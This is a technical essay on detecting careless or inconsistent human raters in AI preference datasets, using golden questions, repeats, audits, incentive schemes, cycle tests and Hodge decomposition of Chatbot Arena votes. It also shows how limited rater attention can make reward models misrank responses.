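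n = [1.645 × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]².

| Check | Agreement, η = 1 | Agreement, η = 0.8 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions that careful raters get right 99% of the time | 0.99 | 0.892 | 57 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 107 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 530 |
| Expert audit, c = 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.716 | 700 |
| Expert audit, c = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 2,800 |

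Golden questions follow the audit formula with an expert who is always right. The row for golden questions uses exact binomial probabilities because the approximation is poor when errors are this rare. OpenAI's summarisation project found 77% agreement between researchers and raters, which would match the audit with c = 0.54 if those raters were fully attentive.

An audit works better if the developer knows how clear each pair is and gives more weight to the clear ones. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal auditor, who knows the true preference probability of every pair, would need roughly 100 to 500 audited items per rater on three of their four datasets. A weekly audit of a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would mean re-judging a few hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling, but would then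 need a way to check the experts.

### When audits beat repeats

An audit gives more information per item than a repeat when c is greater than 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, c would have to exceed 0.9, so a careful rater and the expert would have to agree at least 95% of the time. That much agreement is plausible when one response is obviously unsafe, but not when the responses give advice about necklaces.

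The advantage of repeats depends on careful raters having stable views. For the careful rater described earlier, who picks the better response with probability 0.8 each time, 1 − δ is 0.36. If the expert chooses in the same way, c is also 0.36, so each check needs about 1,900 items. Repeats do better when people disagree with each other but each person sticks to their own view. Agreement in the repeat tests described earlier was about 68% on chatbot responses and 80% on controversial kidney choices, so δ = 0.1 is optimistic for close comparisons.

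If a rater's lapses on the two showings are instead independent, η² replaces η, and expected agreement for the less attentive rater falls from 0.86 to 0.79. About 40 repeats would then be enough.

Neither check measures η directly. Repeat agreement also depends on how close the responses in each pair are, so giving all raters the same pairs to repeat makes the comparison fairer. Audits have a further problem, because c depends on the rater's taste. A careful rater who likes short answers will often disagree with an expert who likes thorough ones, and auditing more items will make the developer more confident in the mistaken conclusion that this rater is careless.

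A test that misclassifies only 5% of careful raters and 5% of careless ones can still flag many careful people. If 100 of 1,000 raters are careless, it will flag about 95 of them and 45 of the 900 careful raters, so about a third of those flagged will be careful. Giving flagged raters a second test before removing them would clear most of the careful ones.

### Consistent without being careful

Repeating a comparison with the responses in reverse order exposes a rater who always clicks left. But a rater who always picks the longer response makes the same choice in either order, and so would score higher on consistency than a careful rater with δ = 0.1, who repeats only 95% of choices.

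Repeat tests also miss raters who give every item the same score, because their answers never change. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), which had people score the quality of explanations, excluded participants who gave every explanation the same score, typically 3.

Expert audits need many items to detect a rater who always picks the longer response. If the expert prefers the longer response in 60% of pairs, this rater will agree with the expert 60% of the time, while a careful rater with c = 0.3 will agree 65% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% error rate in each direction takes about 1,000 audited items.

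Ten golden questions can catch a rater who always picks the longer response if the shorter response is correct in five of them, because that rater will get exactly half right. The developer should also balance the correct answers by position and by any other shortcut that raters might use, such as picking the response with more bullet points. It also helps to count how often each rater chooses the longer response. If a rater did so in 98 of 100 varied comparisons, someone should look at those choices. Some people prefer detail, so the count alone doesn't prove carelessness.

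### Finding golden questions with a reward model

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues argue that golden questions need near-certain answers and the same format as the rest of the work. If a question has no clear answer, a wrong response is only weak evidence that the rater was careless. Raters can also spot golden questions that look different from the others and answer only those carefully.

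Their method starts with the comparisons the developer wants labelled. An existing reward model estimates the probability P that people prefer response A, and the developer ranks the comparisons by certainty, |P − 1/2|. The most certain ones become golden questions, ideally after human experts have removed doubtful cases. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred, and cite work on how raters can exploit a small set. For example, if everyone sees the same ten questions, raters can notice which ones recur and share the answers.

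To test the method, the researchers checked a 27-billion-parameter reward model against the labels in six preference datasets. On the most certain 10% of pairs, it matched the label over 90% of the time in most datasets. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 wrote the labels in one dataset, UltraFeedback, so agreement there isn't evidence about human raters.

With accuracy of just over 90%, the answer key may also contain mistakes, although some of the mismatches must be errors in the original labels. If careful raters match the key 95% of the time, only 36% will get all 20 questions right. A pass rule should therefore allow a few errors.

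The method also inherits the reward model's biases. A model that favours length will be most certain about pairs where the better response is also longer, and a rater who always picks the longer response will get those questions right.

### The Prolific experiment

The same team compared golden questions with instructed checks on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. Ninety raters each chose the safer response in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Seven pairs were ordinary comparisons and two were checks. For 45 raters, the checks were golden questions, on which a reward model gave the better response a probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. Raters who got both checks right received a bonus worth half the base payment.

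| Type of check | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, passed both | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions are better at distinguishing high-quality raters. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each rater's accuracy comes from only seven answers. The observed difference between the two gaps is 4.1 points, and its standard error would be about 5 points even if each group had split evenly between passing and failing.

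The wording of the instructed checks may also have reduced their gap. In one published example, the prompt asks how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. Response 1 advises against the idea, and Response 2 suggests posting negative comments. The added sentence tells raters to select Response 2, so a careful rater who followed the main instruction to choose the safer response would have failed the check.

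The experiment had no group without checks or a bonus, so it provides evidence about which check sorts raters better, but not about whether either check made them more careful.

### Do golden questions test only easy cases?

The ordinary pairs in the experiment were also fairly easy. The researchers used only pairs for which a reward model gave the dataset's preferred response a probability above 0.9, so that they could treat the dataset's label as correct. This was sensible for measuring accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether golden questions predict careful work on close comparisons.

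How well easy questions measure attentiveness depends on how raters are careless. They measure it well if careless raters flip coins, as in the coin-flip mixture, but less well if they skim, as in the temperature model. For example, the choices of a rater with β = 0.5 reflect only half of each score difference. On a golden question that a careful rater would get right 99.99% of the time, this rater is right 99% of the time. On a pair where a careful rater would choose the better response 90% of the time, this rater does so only 75% of the time.

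A developer would need about 300 such golden questions to tell this skimmer from a careful rater with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. With pairs at 0.90, about 65 would be enough. A developer should therefore include some moderately clear questions, score each rater over many of them, and never fail a rater for one wrong answer. The probabilities for these questions should come from the votes of many careful raters, because a reward model's estimate could be badly off on any one pair.

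However, moderately clear pairs are less useful for detecting coin flips. Telling η = 1 from η = 0.8 takes about 200 pairs that careful raters get right 90% of the time, but only 57 golden questions that they get right 99% of the time. Using a mixture of both is reasonable when the developer doesn't know which kind of carelessness to expect.

### Paying for measured quality

A company can use the results of a check to set pay. Both papers by Liu and colleagues model this as a game in which the company announces a payment rule and the rater chooses how much care to take, weighing expected pay against effort. The company can't observe attentiveness, only the results of n checked items. The researchers ask how much worse off the company is than if it could observe attentiveness perfectly, and how quickly that loss shrinks as n grows.

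The simplest rule is a base payment plus a single bonus for reaching a pass mark. Suppose the bonus requires 86% agreement on repeats, the level expected of a rater with attentiveness η = 0.8 when δ = 0.1. To have a 95% chance of the bonus, a rater needs an attentiveness of about 0.90 with 100 repeats, but only about 0.84 with 1,000. More repeats make the result depend less on luck, so a rater can work closer to the pass mark without much risk of missing the bonus.

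The company can respond by raising the pass mark until raters settle at the level of care it wants. But they will settle only just above the mark, where bad luck can still make them miss the bonus. People who dislike risk want extra pay to accept that chance, and this is the main source of the company's loss. Because raters adjust their effort, the chance of failing falls much more slowly with the number of checks, n, than the exponential rate it would follow if their effort were fixed. The company's loss also falls slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

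Under linear pay, each additional agreement earns the same amount, so extra care raises expected pay no matter how many agreements a rater already has. Luck on individual items also averages out. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n with this rule, and that no other payment rule makes it shrink faster. Going from 100 to 400 checked items cuts the loss by 75% with linear pay and by about 56% with a single bonus.

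The quality of the check also matters for pay. Over 100 repeats with δ = 0.1, a fully attentive rater expects 95 agreements and a rater with η = 0.8 expects 86, each give or take two to four. Over 100 audited items with c = 0.3, they expect 65 and 62, give or take five, so linear pay based on the audit would mostly reward luck. To give the same incentive as the repeats, each audit agreement would also have to earn three times as much, which would increase the effect of luck on pay.

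In an appendix to the golden-question paper, Liu and colleagues note that linear pay gives the company less control over how careful raters choose to be, whereas a pass mark keeps them close to a chosen standard. The advantage of linear pay also depends on raters disliking risk. If raters care only about average pay, a steep enough linear rule achieves the ideal result with any number of checks.

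A more serious problem is that raters in these models can choose only how attentive to be, while real raters can also follow a rule, such as always picking the longer response. If pay rises with repeat agreement, that rule earns the maximum for almost no effort, because it scores 100%. Pay should therefore depend at least partly on golden questions with balanced answers, and repeats should serve mainly to flag raters for a closer look.

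These results come from mathematics and simulations. Neither paper compared linear pay with a single bonus using real raters, and the Prolific experiment used only the bonus. In the Mechanical Turk experiment described earlier, stricter accuracy thresholds mostly changed who stayed and had no significant effect on accuracy. Real raters may respond less precisely to incentives than the theory assumes.

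### Quality control in Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how these checks worked for the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in five countries. Raters chose the best of four responses and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country.

Everyone first completed ten training tasks. Of these, 9.4% were attention tests, in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for an essay for a school science project, and the other three responses might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise. These golden questions are very easy, because a rater could pass them by reading the first line of each response.

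The team removed raters who failed two or more tests. But a rater doing ten tasks at that rate would get only about one test, so few raters could have failed twice during training unless the tests were unevenly spread.

Raters worked in queues of 500 people from one country and language, and each queue also had to pass at least 85% of its attention tests before it could start the main work. A guesser passes a four-option test a quarter of the time, so a queue could meet this standard with a fifth of its raters guessing throughout if everyone else passed every test.

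The other main check was asking raters for written reasons. During training, raters had to justify every choice, and auditors graded a random sample of over 1,000 conversations. At least 85% of a queue's justifications had to be of medium or high quality. In the main phase, the team asked for a reason on 28% of choices and removed raters who repeatedly wrote poor ones. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 people, about a tenth as many as the dataset includes.

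Reasons take time to write and grade, and they are indirect evidence about choices. In Wu's experiment, people wrote fluent justifications for choices they had never made. A poor grade might also reflect a rater's English instead of their care. Raters had to write their reasons in English so that the vendor could audit all regions, even when they had judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese.

### Raters who ask an AI

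Zhang and colleagues also removed raters who pasted in copied reasons or whom they suspected of using AI to write their reasons. They don't report how many such cases there were or how they identified AI text. Raters who struggled with English could have used AI only to word their reasons, so a reason written with AI doesn't prove that an AI made the choice.

A rater who lets a chatbot choose is much harder to detect. The chatbot will usually give the same answer to a repeated comparison, particularly when one response is clearly better. It will also get most golden questions right, because the developer picked questions that another model answered with high confidence. It can pass an instructed check that appears in the text, and it may agree with an expert about as often as a careful person would. Paying for measured quality would make this strategy more attractive. The resulting labels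 could pass every check and still record the chatbot's preferences instead of the rater's.

Detection therefore has to rely on how the rater works. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser-based agents, and flagged participants who selected and copied text. It excluded anyone flagged during the initial comprehension check and discarded labels flagged later. The paper acknowledges that no procedure can rule out AI use completely. A rater could still photograph the screen and ask a chatbot on a phone, which the check for copying would miss.

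## Testing whether choices fit a single ranking

A developer can also check whether a rater's choices on different pairs fit a single ranking, without repeating any pairs or comparing the choices with an expert's or a known answer. For example, a rater who picks A over B, B over C and then C over A has made choices that no ranking of the three responses can produce.

### Revealed preference

Economists infer what people prefer from what they buy, which works only if the purchases are consistent. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the main conditions to Samuelson in 1938, Houthakker in 1950 and Afriat in 1967. Under the weak axiom, a shopper who buys basket X when they could have afforded a different basket Y never buys Y when they can afford X. The strong axiom extends this to chains. If the shopper buys X when they could have afforded Y, and Y when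 they could have afforded Z, they never buy Z when they can afford X. The generalized axiom (GARP) allows for indifference, so the shopper may buy Z when X costs the same, but not when X is cheaper.

By Afriat's theorem, any finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when the shopper could have been maximising a continuous, increasing and concave utility function. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, because the theorem runs in both directions, no further test of the same choices could reject a chooser who passes. The check also takes little computation. A standard algorithm needs on the order of N³ steps for N purchases, according to Krishnamurthy (2025) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*.

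If choices pass the test, some objective fits them, but that objective can be terrible, as Andrews stresses. In preference data, a rater who always picks the longer response always passes.

### From budgets to pairs

A comparison is a choice between two items without prices. Under the weak axiom, a rater who picks A over B must not later pick B over A. A repeat test checks this. The strong axiom forbids cycles of any length. Any set of choices satisfies GARP here, because GARP needs a price difference to show that a preference is strict, and a rater who is indifferent between all the responses could choose anything. The cycle test therefore has to treat every choice as a strict preference, which can penalize a careful rater who had to pick between equals.

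If a rater judges every pair, the developer only needs to check sets of three, because any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three. When some pairs are missing, the developer also needs to check for longer cycles. For example, preferring A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A is inconsistent even if nobody compared A with C or B with D.

Allowing ties makes other violations possible. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of language models as judges, found that most violations had the form "A equals B, B equals C, but A doesn't equal C". A careful person could answer this way if the differences between A and B and between B and C were each too small to notice, but the difference between A and C was noticeable.

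### Data that cannot fail

Most preference datasets have one pair per prompt, judged once, so they can't contain a cycle. Even when a prompt has several pairs, the choices may come from different people. HPSv2, a dataset of image comparisons, has one annotator per comparison in its training data, as Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) note in *TASTE*.

The way a large dataset is labelled can also rule out cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences on 300,000 questions, about four per question. It reports cycle rates of 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% for three language models acting as judges, but no rate for people. Most of its prompts come from a collection that infers preferences from Reddit and Stack Exchange scores, counting a newer comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an older one. These labels can't form a cycle because they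 always favour the higher score.

Interfaces that ask for a full ranking also prevent cycles. The 36 pairs from an InstructGPT ranking of nine responses can't contain a cycle, even if the rater ordered the responses at random.

In the *TASTE* dataset, ten professional designers compared four AI-generated images per prompt, two at a time. For each of nine criteria, five designers judged images for 80 prompts, which makes 3,600 sets of six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues found no cycles in any set, though a rate of even 1% would have produced 36. This is surprising, because careful people often change their minds about close pairs. The designers continued "until their ranking was settled", so the software may have hidden inconsistency by skipping comparisons that earlier choices had already decided, or by letting designers revise their answers.

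### How often a coin-flipper passes

Suppose a rater flips a coin on every pair. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2^(n(n − 1)/2) equally likely patterns of choices. Only n! of these patterns match a ranking, so

P(no cycle) = n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2).

| Responses | Comparisons | Coin-flippers who show no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% |

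One prompt with three responses therefore misses three quarters of pure guessers. Over ten such prompts, only 5.6% would escape.

Economists answer the same question about budgets with a simulation called Bronars' test. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave people and a language model 25 budgets each, then simulated shoppers who chose at random. Of the simulated shoppers, 99.9% violated GARP, so passing it was informative.

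Raters who are careless only some of the time are harder to catch. A rater who has a firm ranking but flips a coin on 20% of comparisons will contradict that ranking in 10% of them, a flip rate of ε = 0.1. This rater's choices among three responses form a cycle if the choice between the best and the worst is the only wrong one or the only right one. The chance of this is ε(1 − ε), or 9%, compared with 25% for a pure guesser. A hidden repeat catches the same rater with probability 2ε(1 − ε), or 18%, if lapses are independent. A repeat is therefore twice as likely to catch the rater, but it mostly duplicates a label the developer already has, whereas all three labels in a set of three are new training data.

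Careful raters also produce cycles when the responses are close. If a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they pick A over C 94% of the time. If these choices are independent, they form a cycle in 7.5% of sets, nearly as often as for the rater who guesses on a fifth of comparisons. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found something similar in language models. Judges with more violations also changed their verdicts more often when the order of the texts was reversed (a correlation of 0.93), and the paper attributes most violations to indecision. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, had far more violations than GPT-5.4-nano, but its rankings' agreement with human ratings was not significantly worse.

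### Measuring the distance from consistency

A single slip can produce a cycle, so a pass-or-fail result is too crude for most purposes. Economists have several measures of how badly a set of choices fails, including the Houtman–Maks index, which is based on the largest consistent subset of the choices. The efficiency index is based on how much the budgets must shrink to remove the violations, and a score of 1 means no shrinking. Chen and colleagues measured averages of 0.963 to 0.985 for people across four kinds of decision. Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Pairwise comparisons have no budgets to shrink, so the efficiency index has no direct equivalent for them.

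A natural measure of inconsistency in comparisons is the smallest number of choices one must reverse to remove every cycle. Dropping those choices also removes every cycle, so the total number of choices minus this number is the size of the largest consistent subset.

Suppose a rater judges all ten pairs of five responses. The choices follow the order A, B, C, D, E, except that the rater picks E over A. This creates three cycles:

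- A over B, B over E, E over A
- A over C, C over E, E over A
- A over D, D over E, E over A

Reversing the choice of E over A removes all three, so the fewest reversals is one, and nine of the ten choices are consistent.

Counting cycles makes this rater look much worse. The coefficient of consistency, which Kendall and Smith developed to assess judges, is

ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T is the number of cycles of three and T_max is the largest number possible. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use it to assess language models that prioritise patients and homeless households. T can be calculated from the number of comparisons each response wins. If response i wins s_i comparisons, then

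T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2.

In the example, the responses win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, so T = 10 − (3 + 3 + 1) = 3. With five responses T_max is 5, which gives ζ = 0.4. Random guessing averages 0.5, so one misclick on the most obvious pair has made a careful rater score lower than the average guesser. A misclick between responses adjacent in the ranking, such as B over A, would have created no cycle, because the choices would fit a different ranking.

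Counting reversals treats the misclick more fairly, but one set of five responses is still weak evidence about a rater. Among coin-flippers, 12% need no reversals, 47% need one, 39% need two and 2% need three, so the developer has to add up the reversals over many prompts. Over 20 prompts, a coin-flipper would need about 26 reversals in 200 choices, while someone with firm rankings who misclicks 2% of the time would need about four at most. The count also understates errors, since about half of the coin-flipper's 200 choices would be wrong.

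The coefficient ζ also depends on the number of responses. A rater who flips a coin averages 0.75 with three responses, 0.5 with five and about 0.03 with a hundred. The share of triples that form cycles is easier to compare, because it averages 25% for a coin-flipper with any number of responses. Pokharel and colleagues show that if pairs are missing at random, the share among complete triples, those with all three pairs judged, is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples. But if a rater judges half of the pairs, only about an eighth of the triples will be complete.

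### How often people produce cycles

Recent studies do not seem to report how often an individual's choices between chatbot responses form cycles. The closest recent figure comes from *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), in which people chose between ways of dividing a budget among several issues. Of 76 participants, 69 (91%) showed no cycle in any group of options. One of the others preferred a 25–50–25 split to 42–32–26, and 42–32–26 to 25–32–43, but chose 25–32–43 over 25–50–25.

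Someone choosing by coin flip would give answers that fit a ranking in all three groups of three options 42% of the time, so one person's pass is weak evidence. But 69 of the 76 participants passed, which is too many to be luck. Only 26 of the 76 kept the same order when the researchers changed the scale of the options.

Other studies combine several people's choices and look for cycles in the majority preferences. *TasteRoute* (2026) found majority cycles in 7% of its sets of AI-generated videos. Zhu and colleagues combined five designers' rankings of four images and found cycles for 6–15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Five random rankings of four images would produce a majority cycle 21% of the time. That is well below the 62.5% for a rater who flips a coin for each pair of four items, because each random ranking is free of cycles.

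Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent, as Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three raters rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model's scores then depend on which comparisons are in the dataset. A scores highest if the dataset compares only A with B and B with C, but B scores highest if it compares only B with C and C with A.

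Zhu and colleagues argue that their low cycle rates rule out factions among the designers, because incompatible factions should produce more cycles than random rankings do. But only certain mixtures of three or more factions do so. If five raters belong to two factions with opposite rankings, at least three belong to the same faction, so the majority follows that faction's ranking and the cycle rate is zero.

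### When there are enough votes to estimate probabilities

A cycle in single choices may be bad luck. With many votes on each pair, a developer can estimate the log odds and test the Bradley–Terry model directly. If each log odds is a difference of scores, the values must sum to zero around every cycle:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse. If the log odds sum to zero around every cycle in a connected set of comparisons, a set of scores reproduces them exactly, and those scores are unique apart from an added constant.

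This condition is stricter than the absence of majority cycles. In the earlier coin-flip example with η = 0.8, the majorities form a perfect ranking, but the log odds around the cycle sum to 0.94.

The Hodge decomposition, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) applied to rankings, splits log odds into two parts. The ranking part consists of differences between the scores that fit best by least squares, with more weight on pairs that have more votes. The cyclic part is whatever remains. For three pairs with equal numbers of votes, the cyclic part spreads the sum evenly around the cycle, as in the coin-flip example:

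| Choice | Observed log odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.516 | 1.203 | 0.313 |
| B over C | 1.516 | 1.203 | 0.313 |
| C over A | −2.093 | −2.406 | 0.313 |
| Sum | 0.939 | 0 | 0.939 |

The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the observed log odds, so one can express the cyclic part as a share of the total, here 3.3%.

This measure accounts for how strong a cycle is. *The Network HHD* (2020) compares a cycle in which each item beats the next 99% of the time with one where the rate is 51%. Their cyclic parts have sizes of 7.96 and 0.07, but they are equally inconsistent by a simple count.

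The 2008 paper also separates cycles of three from longer ones. If most of the cyclic part comes from cycles of three, the order of widely separated items is reliable but the order of closely ranked ones is not. If the data record which response came first, *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) also separates the position effect, by averaging the preference for the first item over both orders.

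### Cyclic votes in Chatbot Arena

Xing applied the decomposition to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two language models' answers to the same prompt. The ranking is of models, so the votes for each pair of models come from many prompts. The data had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

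The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total. Some of that is sampling noise, because estimated log odds never sum exactly to zero. To measure the noise, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate votes for the same pairs 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and rarely reached the observed 4.2% (p = 0.008).

The Bradley–Terry model therefore doesn't fit these votes exactly, but comes very close. Chance alone would produce more than half of the cyclic share. After a correction for noise, describing the votes with one score per model loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, out of a maximum of one. The result held when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008), but weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each model.

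Xing theorizes that uneven attention across comparisons produces the cyclic part, but accepts that the votes don't prove it. The cyclic share was largest on coding prompts, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected by chance (p = 0.088), and smaller on creative prompts, at 4.1% against 2.9%. Xing considers this order consistent with the theory because code is hard to evaluate. But mathematical prompts showed no excess, even though checking a mathematical answer also takes attention.

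Xing also warns that combining different people and prompts can create a cyclic part, and that the platform chose which models to compare. Combining them is a serious problem for any explanation based on attention. Suppose every voter is careful, but a fifth of the prompts are so easy that models A, B and C answer them equally well. Votes on those prompts split evenly, like coin flips. If the remaining votes follow the Bradley–Terry scores from the earlier example, the combined log odds are the same as those in the table above, and the cyclic share is again 3.3%.

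### What a cycle can come from

A single careful rater who uses several criteria can also produce a cycle. Suppose a rater cares equally about accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever response wins on two of the three. If the responses rank A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on clarity and C > A > B on brevity, the rater will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This is Condorcet's example with criteria in place of voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as "voters" on language models and found widespread cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes some cycles in language models' choices to a mixture of several consistent orderings.

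Repeating the whole set of comparisons can help separate these causes. The rater who counts criteria will repeat the same cycle, but a coin-flipper who produced a cycle on three responses has only a one-in-eight chance of repeating it. If the data identify each rater, the developer can also check whether a cycle appears in any individual's choices or only in the combined votes.

A set of comparisons without cycles still needs to be repeated, because the judge's ranking may change between runs. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge who picks a ranking at random for each run and answers every comparison accordingly. This judge never produces a cycle, but gives a different ranking each time. Of the three language models they tested, Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs.

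Cycles that change between showings could still come from either careless clicks or close calls, which golden questions can help to tell apart.

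## Recovering preferences when attention is limited

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a medical question and split 50–50. The answers may be equally good, or one may contain a dangerous error that hardly anyone noticed. The Bradley–Terry model gives both answers the same score in either case. Repeat tests can't distinguish the cases either, because a rater who sees no difference will choose the same way whether or not a difference exists.

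Xing describes the first kind of pair as hard because the answers are close, and the second as hard because the difference between them is hidden. Hidden differences are the bigger worry for alignment, since a fluent but subtly misleading answer can produce this kind of split.

### Attention as a cost

Economists have a theory of when people stop looking. Under rational inattention, which Sims proposed in 2003, taking in information is costly, so people gather only as much as seems worth the effort. A rater maximises

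expected payoff − κ × I,

where I is the mutual information between the evidence and the choice (how strongly the choice depends on the evidence) and κ is the cost per unit. Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that the best strategy has a familiar form:

log odds of choosing A = α + (payoff of A − payoff of B) / κ.

Here α is the log odds of choosing A overall, before the rater looks at the particular pair. Caplin and Dean gave the theory a revealed-preference form in the same year.

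For example, a rater might recognise the writing style of a model that gives the better response in 80% of pairs. If picking the better response is worth 2.2κ to this rater, the formula predicts that they choose that model in 98% of the pairs where it is better and in 44% of the pairs where it is worse, so their labels on the latter pairs are close to random. If the model were better in over 90% of pairs, reading the responses would not be worth the effort, and the rater would always choose that model. A bonus for accurate labels raises the payoff, which has the same effect as lowering the cost of attention.

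### The attention multiplier

Xing adapts this formula to preference labels:

log odds of choosing A = b + β × (true value of A − true value of B).

The true value is what the rater would conclude after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is zero or more and varies between comparisons. The default tendency b covers anything that favours a response regardless of its value, such as the position effect or a liking for familiar formats.

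Rational inattention motivates this equation, but Xing does not derive it from the theory. The theory's formula describes choices given one state of the evidence, and averaging over many states generally gives a different formula. In the theory, the default b comes only from the rater's expectations and costs, while Xing lets it include any habit. The results below therefore hold for raters whose choices follow the equation, whatever the reason.

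If b is zero and β is the same everywhere, this reduces to the earlier temperature model, which only shrinks the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a version in which β varies by rater. Xing's version also allows attention to vary within one rater, who might spot a rude reply at once but miss a wrong dose.

Default tendencies can distort the learned rewards even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose A is truly better by 2 and β is 0.5, but B's polished formatting adds 1.5 to its log odds. The log odds of choosing A are then 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, so only 38% of raters choose it. If formatting has the same effect in every comparison, one score per response reproduces all the choice rates. The choices then pass the cycle test, and the reward model learns to give polished formatting a higher score.

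### How the fit can reverse a ranking

When β varies, the Bradley–Terry model can rank responses wrongly even when the majority is right on every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no default tendencies.

| Pair | True difference | β | Observed log odds | Raters who choose the better response | Fitted log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.07 |
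| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.33 |

If raters judge each pair equally often, the least-squares fit matches each response's total log odds against the other two. With C's score set to 0, this gives one equation for A and one for B:

2r_A − r_B = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

2r_B − r_A = −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4

The solution is r_A = 0.27 and r_B = 0.33, so B ranks above A.

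The least-squares fit approximates the Bradley–Terry fit when log odds are small, but Xing confirms that the reversal also occurs with log odds four times as large. At that size, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. When raters judge all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows total wins. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 and B about 128, so B gets the top score because its advantage over C is easy to see.

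This could happen with three answers about a medicine. B says plainly that it is unsafe with alcohol, and C says that it is safe. A gives the same warning as B and also the correct dose, but both are deep in a long text. Raters who compare B with C notice the contradiction, but most who compare A with B or C don't read far enough to find them.

The result also depends on which pairs the developer collects. In the small example, A would regain first place if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other two pairs. This exact triangle can't arise when each prompt has only one pair. But a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, so it would still overweight the kinds of quality that raters notice easily. The small cyclic part in the Chatbot Arena votes suggests that such distortions are mild when averaged over many prompts, though they could be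 larger on individual prompts.

### Why more labels do not settle it

Choices reveal only the sum b + β × difference, and many combinations give the same sum. Each of these explanations predicts that 52.5% of raters choose A:

| Explanation | True value of A minus B | β | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are nearly equal | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
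| B is better, but a habit favours A | −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With a million labels, we could estimate the 52.5% very precisely, but all three explanations would still fit. In general, any true values and any multipliers will fit if b is set to whatever remains. Xing notes that a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior doesn't solve this. A prior can favour one explanation, but then the answer comes from the prior instead of the labels.

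If raters have no default tendency (b is zero) and β is positive, the majority on each pair favours the better response. In the reversal example, a developer could then recover the correct order by looking at each majority separately, but not the sizes of the differences. This requires many votes on every pair. Randomising the order of the responses removes only the position effect, so any default preference for polished responses would remain.

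Low attention also makes each label less informative. If β and b are known, the statistical (Fisher) information that one label carries about the true difference is

β² × p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of choosing A. Halving β on a close pair therefore means collecting about four times as many labels. The table shows how many votes it takes for the majority to be right 95% of the time when the true difference is 1 and there is no default tendency.

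| β | Raters who choose the better response | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 43 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 1,080 |

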